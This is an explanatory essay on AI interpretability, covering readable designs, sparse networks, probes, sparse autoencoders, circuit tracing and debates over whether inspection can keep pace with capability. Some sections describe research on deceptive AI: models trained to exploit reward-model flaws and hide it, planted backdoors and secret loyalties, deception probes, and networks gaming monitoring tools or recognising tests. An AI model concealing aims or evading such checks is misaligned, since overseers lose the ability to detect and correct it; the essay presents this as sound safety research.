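For decades many researchers thought they could avoid opacity by avoiding neural networks. Luke Muehlhauser summarised this view in the 2013 MIRI article that quotes Mitchell. In a logic-based system, people write the machine's knowledge down as statements, such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, test for meningitis". Each statement has a precise meaning, so a reader can look for contradictions, trace a conclusion back to its premises and sometimes prove that the program meets a specification. A network's knowledge is spread across its weights, and inspecting them reveals little. But the methods that predicted best, including neural networks, tended to be the hardest to interpret, while rule systems and decision trees were easy to interpret but limited. Muehlhauser concluded that people who want safe AI could invest disproportionately in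 the transparent methods and in making the opaque ones more transparent.

Muehlhauser called this a common view, not a consensus, and had doubts about it. He suggested that a logical system with 200 rules might be easier to follow than a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities attached) with 200 nodes. But with 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes, the network might be easier to follow, because a user can at least query the Bayesian network for the probability of a given claim. He also wondered how much transparency depends on the software people use to inspect a system, and noted that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no familiar concept may be no clearer than a large neural network.

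John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, turned that last doubt into a general objection in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. His example is a textbook Bayesian network in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. The diagram looks clear because its nodes have labels such as "rain" and "sprinkler", but the mathematics doesn't use those labels, and the program would behave the same if they were replaced with random strings. The reader would then have to work out what each node stands for in the world, which is the same task that researchers face with a neuron. Even with the labels in place, nobody has checked that a node called "tree" responds to trees. Wentworth suggests it may be lucky that neural networks are becoming the dominant approach, because at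 least their opacity is obvious.

In the discussion under Wentworth's essay, one commenter thought the claim too strong, because the two kinds of system may need very different numbers of parts. If a problem takes five unlabelled parts in one system and 5,000 in the other, the first is plainly easier to understand, but people will understand neither if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion. Another commenter pointed out that a Bayesian network comes with a known procedure for drawing conclusions. Researchers would count it as a major advance if they discovered that a neural network was carrying out that procedure on some huge unlabelled diagram, whereas users of a Bayesian network know this from the start.

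A third reply was that systems are opaque because they are learned. A neural network would be readable if someone chose the meaning of every neuron in advance and set the weights by hand, while a Bayesian network with a billion nodes learned from data would be a black box. I think this is the most useful way to frame the problem, and it largely reconciles Wentworth with the older view, since logical systems were readable mainly because people had written them.

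Hand-written systems can also stay readable when they get very large. Another commenter cited the Unity game engine, which models the physical world, and Pixar's RenderMan, which models how light forms an image. Nobody understands all of either, but someone who wants to know how a shadow is drawn can look it up. It is unclear whether a program could learn such code for everything a language model knows. Programs can already learn readable models of handwritten letters, which is encouraging. But a model of the whole world would also need to cover the colour of tyres, what not to wear after Labor Day and when a mathematician should try a particular inequality. It might be a billion times more complicated, and nobody knows how to name all its parts automatically.

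### "Giant inscrutable matrices"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and other critics of neural networks often call them "giant inscrutable matrices", after the tables that store their weights. Some of these critics think researchers should have looked for a more readable way to build AI. Defenders of networks have argued that there probably isn't one, and that any system with the same abilities would be about as hard to read.

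The argument that another design would not avoid most of this opacity has three steps. First, intelligence seems to require a very large number of simple, connected units. Animals became clever by growing more neurons or packing them more tightly, and neural networks outperformed the specialised programs that engineers wrote for translation, speech and vision. Second, networks on ordinary computers are the easiest systems of this kind to inspect, because they calculate in step and anyone can copy their weights, whereas biological neurons fire at their own times and are hard even to measure. Third, most of the remaining difficulty comes from the training material. Text can describe anything that exists or could exist, so a system that predicts text as well as a leading language model does must contain something like a picture of the whole world.

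The evidence from animals is weaker than it looks, because evolution is itself a blind search and would probably find opaque solutions even if readable ones exist. The failure of hand-written programs is better evidence, but it mostly shows that networks got results sooner, which led people to stop working on the alternatives.

Critics also reply that if researchers can work out what a network computes, they could in principle write it down as readable code. That code would be a readable system with the same abilities, and it would make sense to wish that people had built it instead. Defenders answer that a program can exist without anyone being able to find it directly. For example, researchers can convert a network with simple cut-offs into an exactly equivalent decision tree, but the tree might be astronomically large, and a program that searched for such trees from scratch might never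 find it.

That answer is convincing about decision trees but less so about rules written by people who understand the subject. Chess programmers wrote evaluation rules by hand for decades, and the resulting engines beat every human player, though networks like Stockfish's later proved stronger. So in chess, keeping the design readable meant giving up a moderate amount of playing strength. Language is much harder, because nobody has written rules that come close to what a language model can do.

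Another reply is that the world is complicated, but networks add confusions of their own, such as superposition. A network may also carry out the same function in several places, or spread it over many parts that do other things as well. For example, ordinary code for adding two numbers is short and reliable, while a language model's method may be neither.

Some people on both sides like the idea of modular designs. A designer might keep the part of a system that describes the world apart from the part that holds its goals, and train them separately so that neither learns to do the other's job. The description of the world would probably still be hard to read, but the goals and the rules for choosing actions might be quite short. This could improve safety more than an equal gain in readability spread over the whole system. But the parts would have to stay separate, and nobody has shown how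 far a very capable system can be divided before its abilities suffer.

### Networks with few connections

If changing a network's form makes it easier to read, then the training material is not the only source of the difficulty. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested something close to this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 survived, so each neuron had only a few connections and the model could not easily spread a concept over many neurons.

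The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks and searched each network for the smallest part, or circuit, that could do each task with everything else frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well. So much of the opacity of ordinary networks must come from their form, at least for simple tasks.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer contains one neuron that responds to any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later layer contains an attention head, a component that copies information from one place in the text to another. It uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy the mark's type to the end of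 the text. The network then outputs the matching mark.

The researchers understood the circuit for closing lists well enough to predict its mistakes in cases they had not tried. The network has to output one bracket after a simple list and two after a list inside another list. It judges the depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and the network failed to output the double bracket on long nested lists. They could also make it output a double bracket after a simple list by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. The dilution trick also worked on ordinary networks of similar ability.

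Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run, and consider it unlikely that they will ever match the leading models. Making the networks sparser made them easier to read but less capable, though larger networks were better in both respects. Analyzing the circuits took about a researcher-day for each of the three studied, which the team had chosen because they looked simple.

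Most of the surviving weights also remain unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed weights one at a time and recorded which predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, and the researchers tested the rule on new text. The rules held up reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in OpenAI's model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary networks. But 15% is still a small share of a small model, and knowing when a weight matters is little help in understanding what it does. Some of the failures are harmless because many weights hardly affect the output. Among the weights with a large effect in the sparse models, the rules held up for about a quarter.

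OpenAI's team hopes to use sparse networks as guides to ordinary ones. In early experiments, they trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with simple translators between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse network's record of which quotation mark had opened a string, and translated that change into the ordinary network, the ordinary network became much more likely to output the other mark. They suggest using this method on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, which would take far fewer resources than explaining a whole model. They acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case the complexity of the world would limit how simply those models could be explained.

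### Building concepts into the model

The company Guide Labs tries to make a model's concepts readable without making its weights sparse. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes language models in which every prediction must pass through a module of human-understandable concepts. The company released one in February 2026. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model can trace any token it produces to the relevant parts of the prompt, to concepts and to its training data. Users can also turn a concept up or down without retraining.

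This seems to reduce efficiency far less than sparsity does. Steerling-8B trained on 1.35 trillion tokens and performs within range of models that trained on two to seven times as much data. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* also reports that over a thousandfold range of computing power, the models' concepts became better separated as the models grew, which is the opposite of the old trade-off between performance and transparency. But a model with 8 billion weights is small by current standards, so it is uncertain whether the trend would continue up to the most capable systems.

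A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training the module to match labelled concepts might produce a model that looks interpretable even though those concepts have no real effect on its decisions. Guide Labs has a partial answer, because if users turn a concept down and the output changes accordingly, the concept has some effect. But according to the post, the module comes at the end of the network, just before the output. If so, it may show which concepts led to a word, but the layers that selected those concepts are as opaque as in any other model. The module would then help more with explaining a decision than with understanding the mechanism.

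Goodfire proposes to change the search. Its researchers break down the effect of each training example into labelled parts, then choose which parts the model should learn. With the pirate texts, they would keep the maths and drop the accent. Deleting the pirate direction from each update fails because the network finds another way to represent the accent, so the method has to avoid working against what the network learns from the data. Goodfire places this in the wide range of approaches between accepting any solution that gives the right outputs and writing the program by hand. Turing similarly hoped that a teacher who could trace the cause of a weakness would improve the machine faster than random mutation could.

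Goodfire does not propose a less capable design, and it expects models to learn from fewer examples. But so far its methods shape only fairly simple behaviours, and they depend on incomplete tools for interpreting networks. Using those tools in training might also make them unreliable as an independent check, since a network could learn to satisfy the tool without changing its behaviour. Goodfire reports that when it trained a model to make fewer false statements, a detector that read a frozen copy of the model still worked after billions of tokens of training. This result covers only one kind of behaviour, but it shows that the damage can be avoided in some cases. Goodfire suggests using some tools for training and keeping different ones for testing.

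### Systems with readable steps or checkable plans

Some proposals accept opaque components and try to make the system around them comprehensible. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) is a plan by the London AI company Conjecture to build systems that reason as people do. Despite the name, it does not involve copying a brain. Such a system is meant to be good at chess, for example, for the same reasons people are, so that people can follow its steps and know the limits of what it can do. Conjecture aimed to build "predictably boundable systems", which it considered a much simpler goal than AI that reliably shares human values.

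Conjecture withheld most of the technical details because it feared that others would use them in the race to build more powerful AI, so the plan is hard to assess. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* objected that outsiders would have to take the system's safety on trust, as they do with black boxes. It also raised the concern that competitors might copy the design without the precautions. The design would limit capability too, because a system that reasons only in human ways misses solutions people would not have found, such as many of the best moves of chess engines. And if language models carry out the individual steps, people can read what passes between the steps but not how the models do each one.

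*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes an approach that goes further in leaving the AI itself opaque. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves that whatever the AI proposes to do meets the specification, or at least bounds the probability of harm. People would need to understand the model and the specification but could treat the AI as a black box, much as they can check a mate in two without knowing how the chess engine found it.

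The 2024 paper presented a framework, not a working general system. A controller built this way could take only actions the verifier approves, so it would sometimes have to reject a good plan or fall back on a cautious one. That may be acceptable for a power station or a chemical plant, where engineers already have good models. For an assistant that gives advice about anything, the world model would have to include people, and writing it by hand would bring back the problem that led Turing to propose a learning machine. Training could supply the model instead, and Dalrymple and colleagues allow for AI to help build it. But then somebody has to check what the AI wrote, and a world model detailed enough to be useful may be too large to check.

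## How much of a trained network can be read

Networks designed to be readable are either less capable or have not yet been built at the size of the leading systems, so most interpretability researchers study ordinary networks after training. Researchers who have the weights have complete access to the network, and they want to use it to understand how the network works. They have become good at showing that a network represents a particular thing. Explaining everything the network does with that representation is much harder. When people disagree about how well networks are understood, often some are thinking of the first task and others of the second.

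### How the methods work

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. For each token of a text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and passes it from layer to layer. In each layer, attention heads add to this list information copied from elsewhere in the text, and a block of neurons then adds the results of its own calculations. Researchers can record the list, written h, at any layer.

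The simplest tool for reading a model's activations is a probe. To test whether a model represents a statement as false, a researcher collects statements labelled true or false, records the activations h for each, and fits a formula p = σ(w·h + b) that predicts the label, where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the predictions are good on new statements, the information is present in h and lies along the direction w. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research fitted a probe for deception to the model Llama 3.3 70B. With its false alarm rate set to 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers in their tests. They still thought it too weak to be a robust defence.

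A probe can detect only the information that researchers thought to look for, and it can't show that the network uses that information. For example, researchers used probes to find human chess concepts in AlphaZero, but those results don't show that AlphaZero uses the concepts.

Sparse dictionaries are an attempt to list a network's features without knowing them in advance. The researcher assumes that h is roughly a sum of feature strengths times directions, h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ, with far more directions available than h has numbers but only a few strengths above zero at any time. A small extra network called a sparse autoencoder learns both the directions and a rule for finding the strengths. Its training minimises

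|h − Σfᵢdᵢ|² + λΣfᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps the description short, and λ sets its weight. Ideally the penalty would count the active features, but a count changes in jumps and training needs a smooth quantity, so the classic version adds up the features' strengths instead.

In the earlier example of three features stored in two neurons, a text that mentions a dog gives the activations −0.5 and 0.87. Describing these activations takes two numbers using the neurons but only one using the three arrows, so the penalty pushes the dictionary towards the arrows. A person or a language model then looks at the texts on which each direction is active and labels the direction, for example as "dog".

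The penalty makes features appear weaker than they are and removes the weakest ones. If a feature's true strength is s and the dictionary already has its direction, training minimises (s − f)² + λf, where f is the recorded strength. This gives f = s − λ/2, or zero if s is below λ/2. With λ at 0.2, a feature of strength 1 is recorded as 0.9, and one of strength 0.1 is recorded as zero. Later versions avoid the shrinkage, for example by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features, but they also discard the weak ones.

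Dictionaries of this kind list the features present at one point in the network. To trace how features cause one another, researchers train a variant called a transcoder, which takes the same input as a block of neurons and reproduces the block's output. They substitute transcoders for the neurons and run one prompt, holding each attention head's pattern fixed. The effect of one feature on a later one is then the first feature's strength times the weight of the connection between them. The later feature's input is the sum of these effects plus an error term for whatever the transcoders missed. Researchers diagram which features led to the answer, then prune the diagram until a person can follow it.

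Researchers can also test their interpretation of a feature by changing its strength. Adding a positive multiple of the feature's direction d to the activation vector h turns the feature up, and subtracting the feature's contribution turns it off. When Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models in 2024, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

### What would count as a correct reading

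A sensible label for a feature is poor evidence by itself that the feature reflects something the network learned. Heap and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained dictionaries on networks with random weights. The features scored about as interpretable as those from trained networks on the usual automatic measures, although a random network has learned nothing. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features. If the features were simply the network's own parts, the two dictionaries should have agreed much more.

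A reading that sounds right should also let a person predict when the feature will be active in new texts and how the output will change if someone alters it. A description of when a feature is active may not reveal its effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), written by Shone and Dunlap in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model towards the word "John", both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is John the evangelist. An automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

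The hardest requirement is completeness, which means the network should behave as before when researchers delete everything their account leaves out. Dictionaries did badly on this in 2024. OpenAI built one with 16 million features for GPT-4, and when the model's activations were passed through it, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, wrote that using a dictionary at a single layer usually lowers performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the original computing power. Tracing a mechanism takes dictionaries at many layers, and their errors may add up.

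Bushnaq also explained why published scores made dictionaries look better than they were. Most papers used a linear scale to report how much of the loss their dictionary recovered. But a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements take the most training. A dictionary could miss half of the features, or even nine tenths, and raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit.

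### Circuit tracing and the J-space

Anthropic published its most detailed tracing work, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in March 2025. The paper covers Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic describes as a "lightweight production model". Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement model with 30 million features. In one test, they asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which together with features for capitals led to "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

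In another case, the model had to continue a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model wrote any of the second line, and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". This is good evidence that the model planned ahead, because the whole line changed to fit the new ending.

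These are some of the clearest explanations of how a commercial model reaches an answer, but they cover only a small part of what it does. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these diagrams captured only a fraction of the mechanism. Understanding the diagram for a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours. In the companion methods paper, the replacement for a smaller model agreed with the original on the most likely next token about half the time. The method also holds attention fixed, so it doesn't explain why each head attends to particular tokens, which for some tasks is most of the explanation.

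In July 2026 Anthropic announced a finding by Gurnee and colleagues that Claude has a small internal workspace, the J-space, in a band of its middle layers. According to Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026), the model uses it to hold and manipulate ideas without putting them into words. The workspace emerged during training rather than by design. Researchers can read it with a tool called the J-lens, which translates activations into words, so they can see a concept that the model is working with but has not written down.

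The finding interested the neuroscientists whose theory it resembles. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person's thought becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many separate processes at once. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several close similarities between the theory and the finding. They questioned Anthropic's team during the work, and the team ran some of its analyses in response. Other readers were less impressed. *J-Space* (2026), a community explainer, opens by saying that announcements of mind-reading in language models have become familiar, and cites earlier work that traced how models write poems and reason in multiple steps.

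The J-space is small compared with the rest of the network. *Claude's J-space*, an explainer by the technology company noze, estimates that about 90% of the computation runs automatically outside this workspace. How much this matters depends on what an inspector is looking for. A plan that takes several steps and draws on many abilities probably has to pass through such a workspace, if the model has one, but a bad habit might not. For example, the late layers of the chess network Leela push it towards safe moves after the look-ahead has found a better one. A similar bias in a language model could do harm without appearing in the workspace as an idea.

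### Finding a planted aim

An inspector may not need to explain most of a network to find something dangerous in it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and to avoid admitting it. The model also exploited flaws it had only read about, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

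Four teams then looked for the aim without knowing what it was. The three with access to the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only prompt the model, did not. Some of the successful teams used a sparse dictionary, in which features about reward models became active at moments that hinted at the aim. But they could also search the training data for the invented documents, so the result is stronger evidence for the value of access than of interpretability.

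Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to AI agents equipped with interpretability tools. A single agent found the aim in 13% of its attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) broadened the test to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. Tools that read the models' internals sometimes helped, but the investigating agent did best with tools that generated a wide variety of prompts. Some tools worked well in isolation but helped the agent little, because it could not make good use of their output.

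More recently, Shone and Dunlap compared every neuron of an altered model with the same neuron in the original. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors, which appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. They also looked at models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of these training methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge without removing it, which tests of the models' answers alone could easily miss.

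All of these tests probably make the tools look better than they are. Someone planted the behaviour through a short period of extra training, and Minder and colleagues showed in 2025 that such training leaves traces that are easy to read even when the model is processing unrelated text. A real unwanted aim might develop gradually over the whole of training, and there would be no clean original to compare. The auditors also knew that there was something to find. An inspector who finds nothing in a new commercial model has no known answer to check against, and so can't tell whether the model is harmless or the search was poor.

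### The dispute over neurons

Most of this work is based on the belief that single neurons are unreadable because superposition has mixed unrelated features in them. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire who had helped to establish this view while at OpenAI, published an essay rejecting it. MIT Technology Review covered the debate that followed in an article of 19 October. According to a summary of that article (*Media Monitor*, 2026), Cammarata now thinks that the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars have in common.

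Cammarata's essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, also reinterprets the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Researchers had thought the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata objects that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit like it. The last layer of InceptionV1 was hard to interpret, but Cammarata attributes this to faults in the network's architecture and weak tools for studying it. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. At least 99% of the neurons in the last layer were then easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. Smaller versions had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for all cars instead of several for different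 kinds, but they didn't mix unrelated things together.

The essay's main figure for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. A neuron in such a model computes a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where x is its input from the residual stream, g and u are its weights, and SiLU is close to zero when g·x is strongly negative. The neuron then multiplies a fixed direction by a and adds the result to the stream. Because a can be positive or negative, each neuron can push the stream in two opposite directions, which Cammarata counts separately as "poles". About 90% of the poles had one main job, roughly 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% could not yet be explained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

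The percentage depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata argues that neurons grow offshoots during training. One neuron that began by detecting "iy" grew to detect "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it a mixture of jobs. Cammarata warns against treating the percentage as precise, acknowledging that it varies a lot with the threshold for weak activations and with how closely related two things must be to count as one.

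*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical follow-up, replaced some of this judgement with measurements on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen groups, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents experiment on individual neurons and write short descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a removed neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. Agents could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

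The last result is impressive, because a vague description would not have been enough to write such texts. The 95% figure is less impressive, because separating clear cases from unrelated text is easier than predicting a neuron's activity across ordinary text. If a neuron is strongly active in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is right 95% of the time about both kinds of passage, then in a thousand ordinary passages it would flag the one real case and about fifty false ones. Only about one flag in fifty would be correct. The 73% figure also applies to strong activations, where descriptions work best. By Bushnaq's argument, a 2.9% rise in loss may correspond to losing a good deal of training.

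*Media Monitor* reports three sceptical replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

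The figures of 90% and 0.01% measure different things. Cammarata's 90% is the share of neuron poles for which a reader can name a main job. Hilton's 0.01% is about the inner workings as a whole, and naming a neuron's job does not explain how the neuron does it or what the rest of the network does with the result. Each neuron in Qwen3-32B has about 15,000 weights of its own, which a label reduces to a few words. Roughly a fifth of the model's weights belong to its attention heads, which the labels don't cover. In OpenAI's small circuit for closing quotation marks, researchers could explain the behaviour from the labels on the two neurons only after they had also worked out the attention head that combined them.

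Work published in November supports the narrower part of Cammarata's case. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the residual stream, and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly represent concepts related to that fact. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests how this could fit with the older results. The residual stream has much less room than the neuron blocks, so a model gains more by compressing features there, while compressing them everywhere would create too much interference. If that is right, Cammarata's claim about neurons and the earlier findings of superposition in the residual stream are both correct.

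The best evidence on the other side is the number of neurons a model needs for each token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off experiment on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needs per token if the loss may rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one label a second, a person would need 79 hours to read the labels for a single token in the largest model. The number needed also rose with model size in the other three families without separate expert groups, by 1.4 to 6.1 times.

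inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's 92.2% depends on what one counts. The model Goodfire tested has a further group of neurons that every token passes through, which Goodfire left untouched. With that group included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 8%. None of this tests the claim that 90% of the poles have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to examine next.

If neurons are good units, researchers can trace mechanisms in the network itself, without first training transcoders that lose part of it. J Bostock drew this conclusion in a comment on *David Africa's Shortform* (2026), which summarises the essay, and the research group Transluce had already built compact circuits from neurons in 2025. Tracing neurons directly would remove one large source of error from the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it would not by itself shorten the diagrams. In *Datasets Determine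 the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but measures it against the field's original purpose of explaining and anticipating harmful behaviour in untested situations. Descriptions based on a neuron's past activity, however accurate, may be least reliable in those situations.

Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. OpenAI held talks with the company about an acquisition or partnership, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But the model Goodfire measured is open, so outsiders can check the company's numbers, as inneratom-ai has begun to do.

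### Whether the tools will be good enough in time

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for optimism in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wanted something like a brain scan for AI, which would find tendencies to lie or seek power before a model's release. Developers would correct a model by ordinary training and keep the scan as an independent test, as a doctor uses a scan to check whether a treatment has worked. Because of progress since 2021, he thought this was achievable in perhaps five to ten years. But he also thought AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, so he described a race between interpretability and AI capability. Anthropic aimed to have tools that could reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

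The results since then are mixed. Tools now find planted behaviours, and the J-lens can reveal concepts that a model has not written down. But nobody knows how many problems a real model has, so nobody can tell whether the tools "reliably" find "most" of them.

Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that methods like today's can't reliably rule out deception. Every method leaves some of the network unexplained, and a deceptive plan might be there. Failing to find a feature for deception is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't deceive, although finding one is evidence that it does. A very capable system might also represent its plans in a form nobody anticipated. Nanda still recommends interpretability as one layer of protection among several, because tests of behaviour have serious gaps too,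 especially if a model can recognise a test.

How much a safety check adds depends on whether it misses the same models as the other checks. If interviews and internal scans each miss one dangerous model in ten, and their failures are unrelated, together they miss one in a hundred. But the scan adds little if the dangerous models that pass the interview are also the ones whose plans take a form the scan doesn't recognize. The experiment with the four teams is somewhat encouraging, because access to the model's internals and training data revealed what questioning had not.

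Nanda's team has changed its work accordingly. In early 2025 it reported that probes built on sparse dictionaries were worse than plain probes at detecting harmful requests of a new kind, and it made dictionaries a lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) said they were moving from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems where they could measure success. Anthropic has continued to develop dictionaries. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026), preliminary notes from June, calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and introduces a new, "turn-averaged" kind.

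In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott go further. They argue that a network is a complex system, like the weather or a society, whose behaviour arises from a huge number of small interactions, and that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would leave out most of a terabyte-sized model. They point to more than a decade of methods that raised hopes and then disappointed, and recommend working from the top down. For example, a researcher might record a model's activations when it answers honestly and when it lies, then use the difference to monitor or steer it.

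That alternative is close to a probe, so Hendrycks objects less to looking inside models than to explaining them part by part. Cammarata's evidence weakens one premise of the argument, that the parts have no clear meaning of their own. It does not affect the other premise, which looks stronger given the count of 286,000 neurons per token. Defenders of the ambitious programme can answer that a short explanation may leave out nearly everything and still be correct about the one thing an inspector asked, as the diagram for Dallas was. They can also have AI agents do the reading, as Goodfire did, but people who relied on those agents could check only samples of the resulting summary.

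### Whether interpretability speeds up AI

Some people in AI safety worry that understanding networks helps companies build more powerful ones, and there is at least one clear example. In early work, Anthropic identified induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The designers of H3, an alternative to attention published in 2022, used an induction task to find out what their design lacked. H3 was a forerunner of the widely used Mamba architecture.

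Companies now pursue such benefits deliberately. Goodfire, which wants to control what models learn, compares ordinary training to driving with a fogged rear-view mirror and a loosely connected steering wheel. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, two Goodfire researchers discuss using interpretability in training to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that models make with confidence. A model that hallucinates less is safer to rely on, and it is also a better product whose revenue helps pay for the next model.

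The usual reply is that the effect has been small. Most progress in AI has come from larger computers, more data and trial and error, by developers who understood very little about their models. On this view, safety depends more on understanding than capability does, because a developer can use a test score to tell whether a model has become better at mathematics, but not whether it is honest.

The reply was more convincing when interpretability tools were weaker. Tools that can find the cause of a hidden aim will probably also find the cause of a failure in reasoning, and fixing that failure would make the model more capable. It is therefore hard to argue both that interpretability will soon be good enough to make AI safe and that it will do almost nothing for capabilities. A more defensible version of the reply is that interpretability helps safety more than it helps capabilities. Developers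 already have other ways to improve a model's reasoning, so a new one speeds up progress only slightly, but they have few other ways to detect an aim that a model conceals. That favours freely publishing methods for auditing finished models, and being more cautious about discoveries that mainly show how to design or train stronger ones.

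## Whether a machine could have ideas people cannot grasp

Interpretability researchers label what they find inside a network with ordinary words, such as "Texas" or "rabbit". The labels are useful only if the network's concepts resemble human ones. If some of an advanced AI's concepts had no human counterpart, researchers with perfect tools might find them and still not know what they meant.

### Yampolskiy's two claims

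The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that a superintelligent system is bound to have ideas people cannot grasp. His paper *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines two limits, each of which applies to some of an AI's decisions but not all. Unexplainability means that no explanation of such a decision can be both "100% accurate" and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of such a decision.

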